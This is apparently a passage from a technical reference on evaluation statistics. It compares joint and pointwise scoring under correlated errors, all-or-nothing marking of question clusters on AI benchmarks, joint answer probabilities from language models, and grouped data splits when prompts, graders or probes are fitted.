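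### Why the joint ratio is never smaller

Suppose the true means are A's predictions plus θδ, so that θ = 0 if A is right and θ = 1 if B is right. Choosing between A and B is then equivalent to estimating θ. The pointwise score chooses A when the ordinary least squares estimate of θ is below ½. The joint score chooses A when the generalized least squares estimate, which weights the data by Σ⁻¹, is below ½. If Σ is correct, no other linear unbiased estimate has a smaller variance, by the Gauss–Markov theorem, so the joint score cannot do worse.

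The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a direct proof. Applied to the vectors Σ^½δ and Σ^(−½)δ, it says that

(δ′δ)² ≤ (δ′Σδ)(δ′Σ⁻¹δ)

Dividing both sides by 4δ′Σδ gives the squared pointwise Z ratio on the left and the squared joint Z ratio on the right. The two are equal only if Σδ is a multiple of δ, that is, if δ is an eigenvector of Σ. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) proves the corresponding condition for regressions with any number of explanatory variables X, showing that ordinary and generalized least squares always agree if and only if Σ⁻¹X and X span the same space.

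### Shared and within-cluster disagreement

When all the correlations are equal, δ is an eigenvector in just two cases. Either B's predictions differ from A's by the same amount for every member of the cluster, or the differences add up to zero. Any other δ is a mixture of the two. Let q be the share of δ′δ that is constant across the cluster:

q = m × (average of δ)² / δ′δ

In the tuition example, q = 5 × 0.2² / 1 = 0.2. More generally, if B is wrong by the same amount on r of the m observations, q = r / m.

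The noise is different in the two parts. The part shared by the whole cluster has variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is the design effect again, and comparisons within the cluster have variance 1 − ρ. Therefore

δ′Σδ = δ′δ × { q[1 + (m − 1)ρ] + (1 − q)(1 − ρ) }

δ′Σ⁻¹δ = δ′δ × { q / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] + (1 − q) / (1 − ρ) }

Multiplying the two expressions in braces gives the factor by which joint scoring improves the squared Z ratio:

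Gain = 1 + q(1 − q)m²ρ² / { [1 + (m − 1)ρ](1 − ρ) }

The formula also covers many clusters of the same size if q is calculated over all of them together. For clusters of five, it gives these values:

| ρ | q = 0 or 1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.04 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 3.69 |

Joint scoring separates the models better because it weights two kinds of evidence by their reliability. At ρ = 0.5, the noise has variance 3 in the shared part and 0.5 in comparisons between classmates. Joint scoring therefore gives the comparisons six times the weight of the shared part, while pointwise scoring weights both equally.

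If all the evidence is of one kind, joint scoring cannot improve the comparison by reweighting it. Suppose B wrongly assumes that a textbook used by the whole class raises every mark by the same amount. Only the class average then distinguishes the models, and the joint score difference is exactly one-third of the pointwise one. Dividing by three reduces the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the two scores choose the same model on every dataset. If B instead predicts the class average correctly but also predicts that pupils at the front will beat those at the back, the joint difference is exactly twice the pointwise one, and the two scores again always choose the same model.

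The case of a constant shift also arises in medical trials that give a treatment to whole clinics or villages. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, analysing such a trial as if its observations were independent loses no efficiency when the clusters are equal in size, although the error bar still needs correcting. When the sizes differ, the joint score has an advantage even for a constant shift, because it weights the clusters as a mixed model would.

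For given m and ρ, the gain is largest at q = 0.5. This agrees with a general limit in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004), which also compares classification rules with and without correlations. If the noise variance in the noisiest direction is K times that in the quietest, the squared Z ratio can improve by a factor of at most (1 + K)² / (4K). Here K = 3 / 0.5 = 6, so the limit is 2.04.

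An analyst can get most of the gain without a joint density by subtracting each class's average error from its pupils' errors and then adding up ordinary pointwise scores. At ρ = 0.5, this improves the squared Z ratio by a factor of 1.60 when q = 0.2 and 1.75 when q = 0.5, compared with 1.67 and 2.04 for the full joint score. A related effect occurs in regression. When errors are equally correlated and the model has a constant term, generalized and ordinary least squares give identical estimates, by a theorem of McElroy that *Optimal variance estimation without estimating the mean function* (2013) uses. This happens because the fitted constant absorbs the shared error. But subtracting averages also removes all evidence about the general level, so it would be useless for testing the claim about the textbook.

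### Randomly drawn covariates

Many competing models differ in an explanatory variable, or covariate, that varies from one observation to the next without regard to clusters. If its values are random and independent, δ is equally likely to point in any of m perpendicular directions, only one of which is the constant shift. On average q is therefore 1 / m, and the gain becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ² / { [1 + (m − 1)ρ](1 − ρ) }

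With five observations and ρ = 0.5, the gain is 1.67. Fan and colleagues' general formula for random differences, the average of the reciprocals of Σ's eigenvalues, gives the same number. As clusters grow, the gain approaches 1 / (1 − ρ), because the shared error can be estimated almost exactly from a large cluster. So however large the clusters are, joint scoring can at most double the squared Z ratio when ρ = 0.5 and raise it by about 11% when ρ = 0.1.

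A gain in the squared Z ratio reduces error rates less than it might seem to. Fan and colleagues give an example in which the squared ratio triples and say the error rate falls from 30.9% to 6.7%. But that calculation triples the Z ratio itself, from 0.5 to 1.5. Tripling its square raises Z only to 0.87, which gives an error rate of about 19%.

In several of the time-series and spatial simulations, the candidates also differed in randomly drawn covariates. This is a mixed case, with q between 0 and 1, so joint scoring should help. Each covariate's effect also spread to later months or neighbouring cells in the same way as the noise. If the parameters are known and a whole series gets one joint score, the joint Z ratio is the same at every strength of dependence, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ undoes the spreading. The pointwise ratio falls as dependence grows. For a long series in which each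 value is φ times the previous one plus the covariate's effect and new noise, joint scoring raises the squared ratio by a factor of about (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²), which is 1.7 at φ = 0.5 and 9.5 at φ = 0.9. The constant joint ratio fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that joint score differences hardly changed as dependence increased.

But it does not explain why the pointwise score sometimes favoured the worse candidate on average. That cannot happen when A has the true means, since ½δ′δ is always positive. It can happen when both candidates are wrong, as they were in that experiment. Suppose that A predicts all five marks one standard deviation too high, while B is right about four pupils and 1.5 too high for the fifth. At ρ = 0.5, the average penalty relative to a model with the true means is as follows:

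| | Pointwise | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| A: all five marks too high by 1 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| B: one mark too high by 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.88 |

B has the better pointwise score and A has the better joint score, and more data would only make each result more certain. A joint score penalizes a shared error lightly because a bad day could easily have affected the whole class. The joint score is therefore guaranteed to be at least as good as the pointwise score only when one candidate has the true means, or when the user accepts the joint score's definition of the better model.

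### The cost of a wrong covariance

The derivation also assumed that both models know Σ. Suppose instead that the observations are independent but both models assume ρ = 0.5. The joint score difference then has mean ½δ′Σ⁻¹δ, as before, but its variance is δ′Σ⁻²δ, because the true covariance of the errors is the identity matrix. For a cluster of five, the squared Z ratio changes by the factor

[q/3 + (1 − q)/0.5]² / [q/9 + (1 − q)/0.25]

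At q = 0.5 the factor is 0.66, a loss of a third. The joint score discounts the class average, even though that average is as reliable as any other evidence when the marks are independent. The loss is greatest at q = 0.86, where the factor is 0.49. The mean remains positive, so the joint score still favours A on average, but with more noise.

A moderately wrong value of ρ does much less damage. The following table gives the gain over pointwise scoring for clusters of five with q = 0.5:

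| True ρ | Models assume the true ρ | Models assume 0.2 | Models assume 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 1.67 | 2.04 |
| 0.7 | 3.69 | 2.04 | 3.44 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.5 is better than ignoring the correlation whenever its true value is above about 0.18. Assuming a more cautious 0.2 achieves less of the possible gain but loses little if the observations are independent.

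Wiens (2024), in *To ignore dependencies is perhaps not a sin*, argues on theoretical grounds for ignoring correlations. Among generalized least squares estimates, ordinary least squares has the smallest worst-case loss over a broad class of covariance matrices, which includes equally correlated errors. Assuming a particular wrong covariance can make the worst case arbitrarily worse. But the result depends on what the class contains. To allow for correlations up to some maximum, Wiens also includes independent errors with a much larger variance, and these are the worst case.

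If the variances stay at 1 and only ρ is uncertain, whether it is safer to ignore ρ depends on q. The figures here are worst cases for clusters of five with ρ anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and they give the squared Z ratio as a fraction of its value for independent observations with pointwise scoring. At q = 0.5, joint scoring that assumes ρ = 0.5 has the better worst case, 0.66 against 0.57 for pointwise scoring. At q = 0.2, pointwise scoring has the better worst case, 1.00 against 0.86.

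The pattern of the correlations matters as well as their strength, because assuming a plausible but wrong pattern can be much less efficient than assuming independence. Liang and Zeger (1986), in *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models*, developed a way to analyse repeated measurements that allows the assumed correlation pattern to be wrong. For ten measurements per person and a covariate that tended to rise over time, they compared the efficiency of several assumed patterns with that of the correct one. When every pair of measurements had a correlation of 0.7, assuming independence was 99% efficient, while assuming that the correlation faded as measurements grew further apart in time was only 72% efficient.

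The lowest efficiency in their table, 23%, came from assuming a correlation of 0.7 between successive measurements and none between other pairs. Ten measurements cannot have that pattern, because some weighted sums of them would have negative variance. The high efficiency of assuming independence also depended on the design, and fell to 82% when the number of measurements per person varied from one to eight.

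An analyst usually has to estimate the correlations, and their number grows quickly. Five observations have 10 pairwise correlations and 50 have 1,225. Bickel and Levina proved that if the number of measurements grows faster than the number of training cases, a classification rule that estimates every correlation can end up no better than random guessing. A rule that ignores the correlations can still do well, provided K stays bounded. In a leukaemia dataset, the rule that ignored them did much better than the one that estimated them, even though K was roughly 30, which would allow up to an eightfold improvement in the squared Z ratio if the correlations were known.

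Assuming that all correlations are equal leaves only one number to estimate, which is far easier with a few dozen clusters. But K then grows with cluster size, which increases the possible gain and also the possible loss if the value is wrong.

These results apply to the log score, and scoring clusters jointly with a different rule may not have the same effect. The energy score, a popular alternative, measures the distance between the observed values and random draws from the prediction, with an adjustment for how spread out the draws are. It does not multiply the errors by Σ⁻¹. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) cites a finding that the energy score changes by only 7% when the true correlation is perfect and the forecast assumes none. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), it changed by only 5% when the true correlation was −0.8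 and the forecast was 0.3. These percentages do not directly measure how well the score separates models, since a small difference can be decisive if it varies little between datasets. An analyst using the energy score would have to calculate its Z ratio separately.

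## Joint scoring when answers are marked right or wrong

Joint scoring helped in the last section because each statistical model predicted how the observations in a cluster vary together. Right-or-wrong marks include no such prediction, but an evaluator can still score a passage as a unit by weighting its average result, giving one mark for the whole set of questions, or, with more access to the system, finding the probability that the system assigns to all the correct answers together. Calculations below without a cited source are original to this reference.

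### Weighted averages of cluster results

Write the paired difference on item i of cluster c as

d_ic = τ + g_c + e_ic

Here τ is the overall gap between systems A and B, g_c is the extra lead that A has on source c, and e_ic is the noise on a single item. Variances are in units of the variance of d_ic, so g_c has variance ρ and e_ic has variance 1 − ρ. For any item weights that add up to 1, the weighted average of the d_ic has expected value τ.

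If every cluster has m items, the plain average is the best linear unbiased estimate, meaning that no other weighted average with the right expected value has a lower variance. Items in the same cluster are interchangeable, so they should get equal weight. Each cluster average then has the same variance, v = ρ + (1 − ρ) / m. If cluster c gets weight w_c, the weighted average has variance v Σ w_c², which is smallest when the weights are equal. This is why the gain from joint scoring was exactly 1 in the example of the textbook that raises every mark in a class by the same amount. However strong the clustering is, the evaluator can correct the error bar but cannot make the comparison less noisy by reweighting.

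Unequal clusters leave some room for improvement. The average of a cluster with m_c items has variance ρ + (1 − ρ) / m_c, and the best weights are proportional to the reciprocals of these variances. Take again a benchmark with ten clusters of one item and ten of nine. The variance of the estimated gap is as follows:

| ρ | Equal item weights | Equal cluster weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
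| 0 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.042 |

At ρ = 0.5, the average of nine items has a variance of 0.56, compared with 1 for a single item. A nine-item cluster should therefore count 1.8 times as much as a single-item cluster, but the plain average over items counts it nine times as much. With equal item weights, the evaluator would need 29% more sources to match the precision of the optimal weights.

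Equal cluster weights achieve most of this gain without an estimate of ρ, but they do worse than equal item weights when ρ is below about 0.36. Optimal weights also lose their advantage if the evaluator's estimate of ρ is far off. Weights chosen for ρ = 0.5 give a variance of 0.021 when the true ρ is 0.1, which is somewhat worse than equal item weights.

Many benchmarks have clusters too similar in size for optimal weights to matter. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports three to five questions per RACE passage. If passages with three, four and five questions were equally common, optimal weights would reduce the variance by less than 3% even at ρ = 0.5.

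The new weights also change what the average estimates if A's lead depends on cluster size, as it may when benchmark makers write more questions about harder documents. Suppose A leads by 4 points on the nine-item sources and by 16 points on the single-item ones. Equal item weights give 5.2 points, which is A's expected lead on a randomly chosen item. Equal cluster weights give 10 points, which is its expected lead on a randomly chosen source. The optimal weights give 8.3 points, which depends on ρ and is not the expected lead on either a random item or a random source.

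With 20 sources, that bias might be worth accepting. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 10.7 to 9.4 points, which outweighs a bias of 3.1 points. With 200 sources, the standard errors would be 3.4 and 3.0 points but the bias would still be 3.1, so the plain average would estimate the lead on a random item more accurately. An evaluator should therefore decide whether items or sources count equally before looking at precision. Miller's clustered formula works for either choice if each deviation is multiplied by its item's weight.

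### One mark for the whole cluster

All-or-nothing marking gives credit for a cluster only if every answer in it is right. It is meant to catch systems that get answers right for the wrong reasons. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applied it to sets of slightly altered test questions. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives the example of two questions about the plant genera Marsilea and Brabejum, one asking which has more species and the other which has fewer. A system that always answers "Marsilea" gets half marks if the questions are scored separately, but no marks under all-or-nothing marking.

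*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to images. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as one describing a tree in a shopping cart and the other a shopping cart in a tree. A system rates how well each caption fits each picture. It passes the text test if it prefers the right caption for both pictures, and the image test if it prefers the right picture for both captions. The group score counts an example as correct only if the system passes both tests. Thrush and colleagues added this score because earlier work had found that marking twin sentences separately tends to overestimate performance.

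A system that rated the pairings at random would pass the text test a quarter of the time and both tests a sixth of the time, according to *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022). To pass both, a system must rate the two correct pairings above the two wrong ones, which is one of six equally likely ways to choose the top two of four. The chance of passing both is higher than a quarter of a quarter because the tests use the same four ratings.

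A system can score above chance under one way of marking and below chance under the other. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), SigLIP 2-Giant, a system that matches images with text, passed the text test on 38.75% of examples, well above chance, but its group score was 13.25%, below chance.

Several recent benchmarks use group marking. *PURE* (2026), which tests matching identities across text and images, has a task with yes/no questions in groups of four and gives credit only when all four answers are right. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has four questions about each of 800 videos. For some groups, the score is the square of the share of right answers, so two out of four earns a quarter of the credit. Other groups follow a chain of reasoning, for example from the signs that a character has died to the conclusion that the death was faked. In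 these groups, right answers after the first mistake earn no credit.

These scores measure how reliably a system gets everything about a source right, which is what matters to someone who needs every clause of a contract read correctly. But the scores depend on how mistakes are spread across sources as well as on how many there are. With five questions per passage and 90% of answers right, the share of passages with no mistakes can range from 50%, if every mistake is on a different passage, to 90%, if each passage with a mistake has all five answers wrong. If mistakes are independent, it is 59%.

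All-or-nothing marking often makes the gap between two systems look larger. Suppose that A is right on 90% of items and B on 85%, that clusters have five items, and that all results are independent, both between items and between systems:

| | A | B | Gap | Standard deviation of the gap on one cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five marks | 90.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 points | 20.9 points | 0.24 |
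| All five right | 59.0% | 44.4% | 14.7 points | 69.9 points | 0.21 |

All-or-nothing marks almost triple the gap, but they increase the noise even more. On 100 clusters, B would come out ahead about 0.8% of the time with ordinary marks and 1.8% with all-or-nothing marks. The evaluator would need about 30% more clusters with all-or-nothing marks to make as few mistakes as with ordinary marks.

All-or-nothing marking loses information because it treats four right answers out of five the same as none. If items are independent and equally hard, and the two systems are close, the squared ratio of gap to noise falls to a fraction

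p^(m−1) / [average of 1, p, p², …, p^(m−1)]

of its value under ordinary marking, where p is the accuracy and m the number of items per cluster. The numerator is the smallest of the m numbers in the average, so the fraction is always below 1. For clusters of five, it is 0.90 at an accuracy of 95%, 0.80 at 90%, 0.43 at 70% and 0.16 at 50%. The loss is therefore mild for systems that are nearly always right and severe for weaker ones.

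Real results on the reading benchmark QuALITY are close to the worked example. Eltahir and colleagues divided its questions into 300 groups of five, each about one article. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 91.6%. They answered all five questions in a group correctly 78.7% and 64.3% of the time, close to the 79.4% and 64.5% expected if mistakes were independent. Scoring whole groups widened the gap between the models from 3.9 to 14.4 points, but the ratio of the gap to the noise on one group fell from about 0.25 to 0.23, ignoring any correlation between the two models' results.

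On the harder science questions of GPQA, also in groups of five, three systems scored between 31% and 36% on individual questions. None of them got every question right in any of the 83 groups, so all-or-nothing marking could not distinguish them.

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, provide a more direct check. They replaced the numbers in competition problems with variables, generated up to five variants of each problem, and reported two scores. The loose score is the average over variants, and the strict score gives credit only when a system solves every variant. They also estimated how much each score varies with the luck of individual attempts. The table compares two systems with 32 billion parameters, DAPO-Qwen-32B and SRPO-Qwen-32B:

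| Benchmark | Gap, loose | Gap divided by noise, loose | Gap, strict | Gap divided by noise, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-AMC23 | 11.8 points | 4.0 | 18.3 points | 3.3 |
| VAR-AIME24 | 4.0 points | 1.0 | 0.6 points | 0.1 |
| VAR-AIME25 | 7.0 points | 2.4 | 6.7 points | 1.7 |

The strict score separated the two systems less clearly on all three benchmarks. These figures measure only the chance variation between attempts on a fixed set of problems, not how the scores would vary with different problems. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score as the main measure and report that their method gives more stable results than the original benchmarks. The added stability comes from having more questions (130 variants in VAR-AIME25, compared with 30 problems in the original), and the loose score benefits more from them.

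All-or-nothing marking does reduce noise relative to the gap in one situation, when a system either understands a source and gets everything right, or guesses. With four yes/no questions per source, as in *PURE*, a guessing system gets half of them right on average, and variation in the number of lucky guesses adds noise to the ordinary score. It gets all four right only one time in 16. If A understands 60% of sources and B 50%, the ratio of gap to noise on one source is 0.118 with ordinary marks and 0.135 with all-or-nothing marks. Ordinary marking would therefore need 30% more sources to compare the systems equally well, or about 14% more if each question had four options.

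This is probably the best statistical argument for group marking, but it requires almost complete dependence within clusters, and the QuALITY results look very different. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.5% of questions correctly. If it had either understood each article or guessed, it would have got about 94% of groups entirely right, but it got only 78.7%.

Group scores can also make a system look inconsistent when it is mainly less accurate. *Video-MME-v2* divides each system's group score by its accuracy and treats a low ratio as a sign of weak consistency. The ratio was 75% for Gemini-3-Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. Under the squared rule, a system with accuracy p and completely independent mistakes would have a ratio of 0.25 + 0.75p. This formula gives 75% and 43% for the two systems, and it comes within about three points of the published ratio for all eight systems in the comparison,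 even though it ignores the stricter rule for chains of reasoning. Most of the difference in the ratio therefore comes from the difference in accuracy.

Johnson and Marasović proposed a remedy for this problem, called relative consistency. It is the probability that an equally accurate system, with its right answers scattered at random, would get no more groups entirely right than the system being scored. In one of their comparisons, two systems got nearly the same share of pairs entirely right, 17.3% and 17.6%. The first had an accuracy of 55.3% and a relative consistency near zero. The second had an accuracy of 40.1% and a relative consistency of 97.8%, so its right answers were much more concentrated in the same pairs. The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard, so a system can also get a high value because some pairs are easier than others.

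A benchmark can report both group scores and item scores instead of choosing between them. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about aerial video, reports group scores for consistency and for chains of evidence but calculates its main score from individual items.

### A joint probability for all the answers

Joint scoring in the original sense needs a probability for the whole set of correct answers. Language models can provide one, because they generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Let x be the passage and its questions, and let a_1 to a_m be the correct answers. By the chain rule of probability,

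log p(a_1, …, a_m | x) = Σ_i log p(a_i | x, a_1, …, a_{i−1})

An evaluator can calculate this as follows:

1. Give the system the passage and the first question, and record the probability of the correct answer.
2. Add the correct answer to the text, whatever the system would have chosen, then ask the second question and record the probability of its correct answer.
3. Continue to the last question and add up the logarithms.

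For a pointwise score, the evaluator would instead restart from the passage alone before each question. Most benchmarks ask their questions separately like this. The system's answers are then independent of each other given the passage, so the joint and pointwise scores are identical. They can differ only if the evaluator asks several questions in one conversation.

Suppose, for example, that three questions on Alice's letter depend on whether she read the message on the envelope. System A gives a 60% probability to the reading in which she did. Under that reading it gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, and under the other reading 0.2. System B gives each correct answer a probability of 0.65, whatever came before:

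| | A, each question separately | A, after the earlier correct answers | B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Second question | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Third question | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Total log score | −1.43 | −0.82 | −1.29 |

B has the better pointwise score, but A has the better joint score. Each correct answer is evidence for the right reading of the story, and A's later probabilities reflect that evidence.

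This example also shows the main objection to the method, which is that the joint score tests what a system does after seeing part of the answer key. A system that misread the passage could recover because the answer to one question gives away the next. This is a useful ability, but a different one from reading. Someone who will ask single questions and won't correct earlier mistakes has good reason to prefer the pointwise score. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) argues similarly, about neural networks in general, that the right choice depends on the application and that users more often want separate predictions.

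The order of the questions can also change the total, because a language model's probabilities, unlike those of a true joint distribution, are not guaranteed to give the same total in every order. An evaluator would have to fix the order in advance or average over several orders.

Access is a bigger practical obstacle, because the evaluator needs the probability of a specified answer, even one the system considers unlikely, and an interface that returns only text doesn't provide it. Miller recommends using such probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks where they are available, because this removes the random variation of a single attempt. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this reduces the variance of a system's average score by two-thirds. The reduction does not require joint scoring.

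Miller's method works only if the system answers without first writing out its reasoning. When a system does reason first, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which nobody can calculate exactly. The evaluator could instead run the system many times on the whole set of questions and count the runs in which every answer is right. If there are none in 20 runs, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The approach is therefore least practical for hard questions.

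Even with full access, the advantage derived for statistical models is not guaranteed for AI systems. The derivation assumed that the outcomes were random draws and that one candidate predicted their averages correctly. An answer key is fixed, and neither AI system is the process that produced it. Log scores also have no lower limit. If a system gives one correct answer a probability of 0.001, its score falls by 6.9 points, which can outweigh the results on several other passages. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether joint scores would separate two AI systems more clearly than pointwise scores.

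An evaluator could instead fit a statistical model to the marks, such as the beta-binomial model from earlier, and score its joint prediction of the marks on a held-out passage. This would help the evaluator choose between two descriptions of how the marks vary. But the score would measure the quality of the statistical model's predictions, so it would not show whether A or B was the better system.

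### Earlier work on neural networks

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind studied joint predictions of neural networks to find out whether a network's predictions show what it has yet to learn. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters predicting coin tosses. One believes that each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. The other believes that the coin always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that it is always heads. They give the same probabilities for any single toss, but for ten tails in a row, the first gives a probability of about one in 59,000 and the second gives one in three.

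The difference matters for decisions. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a customer whose taste it doesn't know, and wants the customer to like at least one. If both films suit everybody moderately well, the customer has a 62% chance of liking each, but a more than 10% chance of liking neither. The customer is almost certain to like one if the films suit different types of customer, even though each film then has only a 50% chance. The second pair is therefore better, but only a joint prediction shows this, because the individual chances favour the first pair.

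*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) then tested seven ways of training networks on artificial classification problems. It measured how far each network's log score fell short of the score the true probabilities would get. On single predictions, the shortfall was between 0.122 and 0.130 for every method. On sets of ten predictions scored jointly, it ranged from 0.95 to 1.38. Accuracy was between 79.0% and 79.6%, so marking the answers right or wrong would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

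Two of the methods differed only in one component, which makes the networks in a group disagree more where they have little data. Adding it barely changed the single-prediction shortfall (from 0.128 to 0.129) but reduced the joint shortfall from 1.36 to 1.02. The joint score also predicted how well the networks did on a task that required a series of decisions, while the single-prediction score did not significantly predict this.

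In the *Testbed* results, the joint score measured a quality that single predictions do not contain, so the pointwise score could not have shown it with any amount of extra data. This advantage is different from the more reliable choices that Cooper and colleagues found.

Joint scoring added little when the inputs were unrelated. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, showed that ten inputs drawn at random from a large space are rarely similar enough for one outcome to help predict another. In a logistic regression with five or more input variables, even scoring 10,000 random inputs jointly did not clearly separate a forecaster with the right joint distribution from one that treated every outcome as an independent coin toss.

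Osband and colleagues solved this by drawing two inputs at random and filling each set of ten by repeatedly choosing between those two. Repeating a single input would not work, because a network that wrongly treats all outcomes as related would get a perfect score. With this design, they found on real datasets too that well-tuned methods performed similarly on single predictions but differed clearly on joint ones. Clusters of benchmark items already supply related inputs, but for the same reason an evaluator should sometimes score questions from two passages together, to catch a system that lets its answers about one passage influence its answers about another.

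Later work has mostly used joint scores to judge methods of estimating uncertainty. *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network add-on that reduced an image classifier's joint loss by more than half while hardly affecting single predictions. It proposes the same add-on for the language model Llama-2. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that the criterion requires a network that can express a joint distribution. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses the two-input design, again with sets of ten predictions, to evaluate the part of its system that estimates uncertainty.

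None of these studies compares AI systems on benchmark items that share a source, and no published test appears to do so. Such a test would be fairly simple to run with two open-weight language models. The evaluator would calculate both log scores on every passage of a reading benchmark, then repeatedly resample the passages to see which score gives the larger gap between the models relative to noise. Asking the same questions in the same order without the earlier answers would show how much of any difference came from revealing the answer key.

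## What a grouped split holds out when the AI system is already trained

Cross-validation refits its statistical models for every split, but a trained AI system stays the same whichever items an evaluator holds out. Suppose an evaluator divides 100 reading questions on 20 passages into ten equal parts, scores the system on each part and averages the ten results. The average is the system's score on all 100 questions. Grouping the questions by passage cannot change that score, because nothing is fitted during the evaluation and so no information about a passage can leak into the system.

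When the system is already trained, a split therefore only selects test items. An evaluator who reports results on five of the 20 passages gets a wider error bar without making the test stricter. This is the main weakness in the analogy with time series and spatial data. Grouped splits do matter when someone fits or chooses something using some benchmark items and then tests it on others.

### Where something is still fitted

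Fine-tuning is the most obvious case. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a coding system trained and tested on tasks from 12 repositories. Five repositories are only in the training set, six are only in the test set, and the largest, which supplies nearly half of the tasks, is in both. Of the 109 code-generation tasks in the test set, 47 come from this shared repository and 62 from the six that are only in the test set. A single success rate for all 109 would mix the ability to solve new tasks from a repository used in training with the ability to solve tasks from other repositories.

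Choosing a prompt is also a kind of fitting, even though the system's weights don't change. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on two questions from each of 20 passages and keeps the prompt with the highest score. The prompts are equally good overall, but each suits some passages better than others, to the same degree as the two AI systems in the earlier example with ρ = 0.3. On average, the best of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 9.8 percentage points here. The match between prompt and passages accounts for 46% of that lead. If the evaluator then tests the winner on the other three questions from each passage, the result will overstate its performance on new passages by about 4.5 points. Choosing and testing on separate passages removes this bias.

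A team that calibrates an automatic grader against human marks has the same problem if answers to one question are in both the calibration data and the test data. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) explains why for a similar case, a method that estimates whether a system's reasoning will lead to the right answer. Attempts at the same question share answer formats and clues to its difficulty, even when their wording differs. The paper therefore keeps all attempts at a question on the same side of every split, including the splits for calibration and for choosing thresholds.

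Probes are small statistical models that researchers fit to a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave language models long random sequences generated by a process with hidden states, then used probes to estimate the probabilities of those states from the activations. The probabilities change slowly, so a random split puts test positions between very similar training positions. Even so, across 240 combinations of language model and process, the median share of variance explained was only slightly higher with a random split (0.986) than when the test used a different sequence (0.976).

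But the difference was large for one process. With the language model Qwen3.5-9B and one setting of the process, the share fell from 0.88 to 0.74 on a different sequence, and to 0.64 when the probe was fitted on the first fifth of the positions and tested on the rest. Under these two stricter splits, the probes also did steadily worse as a parameter of this process rose, a trend that the random split hid.

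### Random and grouped splits compared

Some statistical models predict whether an AI system will succeed on a given item. Benchmark designers can use them to estimate how hard new tasks will be before paying for any runs. Researchers usually judge these models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

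Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, compared logistic regressions that predicted whether an AI agent's run would fail. One used only the size of the run, such as its number of steps, and another added four measures of how much the steps depended on earlier ones. On 600 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the extra measures raised the AUC by 0.085 when Zhao split the data by run. These runs covered only 35 tasks, so a test run usually had other runs of the same task in the fitting data. When Zhao kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, the extra measures lowered the AUC by 0.011. On tau-bench, which tests agents that use databases, the gain fell from 0.046 to 0.028.

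Only five of the 35 SWE-agent tasks had any successful run, so the loss of 0.011 is very uncertain. Still, the grouped split gives no evidence that the extra measures help predict results on new tasks from this collection.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) has a larger comparison, with 15 language models and 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. It compared three ways to predict success on an item. The first used ratings of 19 features of the item, such as how much logical reasoning it demands. The second used word embeddings, which represent the text as numbers, and the third was a fine-tuned Llama model that read the question. These are the average AUCs, with more weight on the more accurate language models:

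| Predictor | Random items held out | Whole tasks held out | Whole benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the item | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

With random splits, the ratings and the fine-tuned Llama performed almost equally well, but the ratings did clearly better when whole benchmarks were held out. The embeddings did worse than chance on held-out benchmarks. This can happen because the remaining items are easier on average when a hard benchmark is left out, so the predictions for the hard one are too high.

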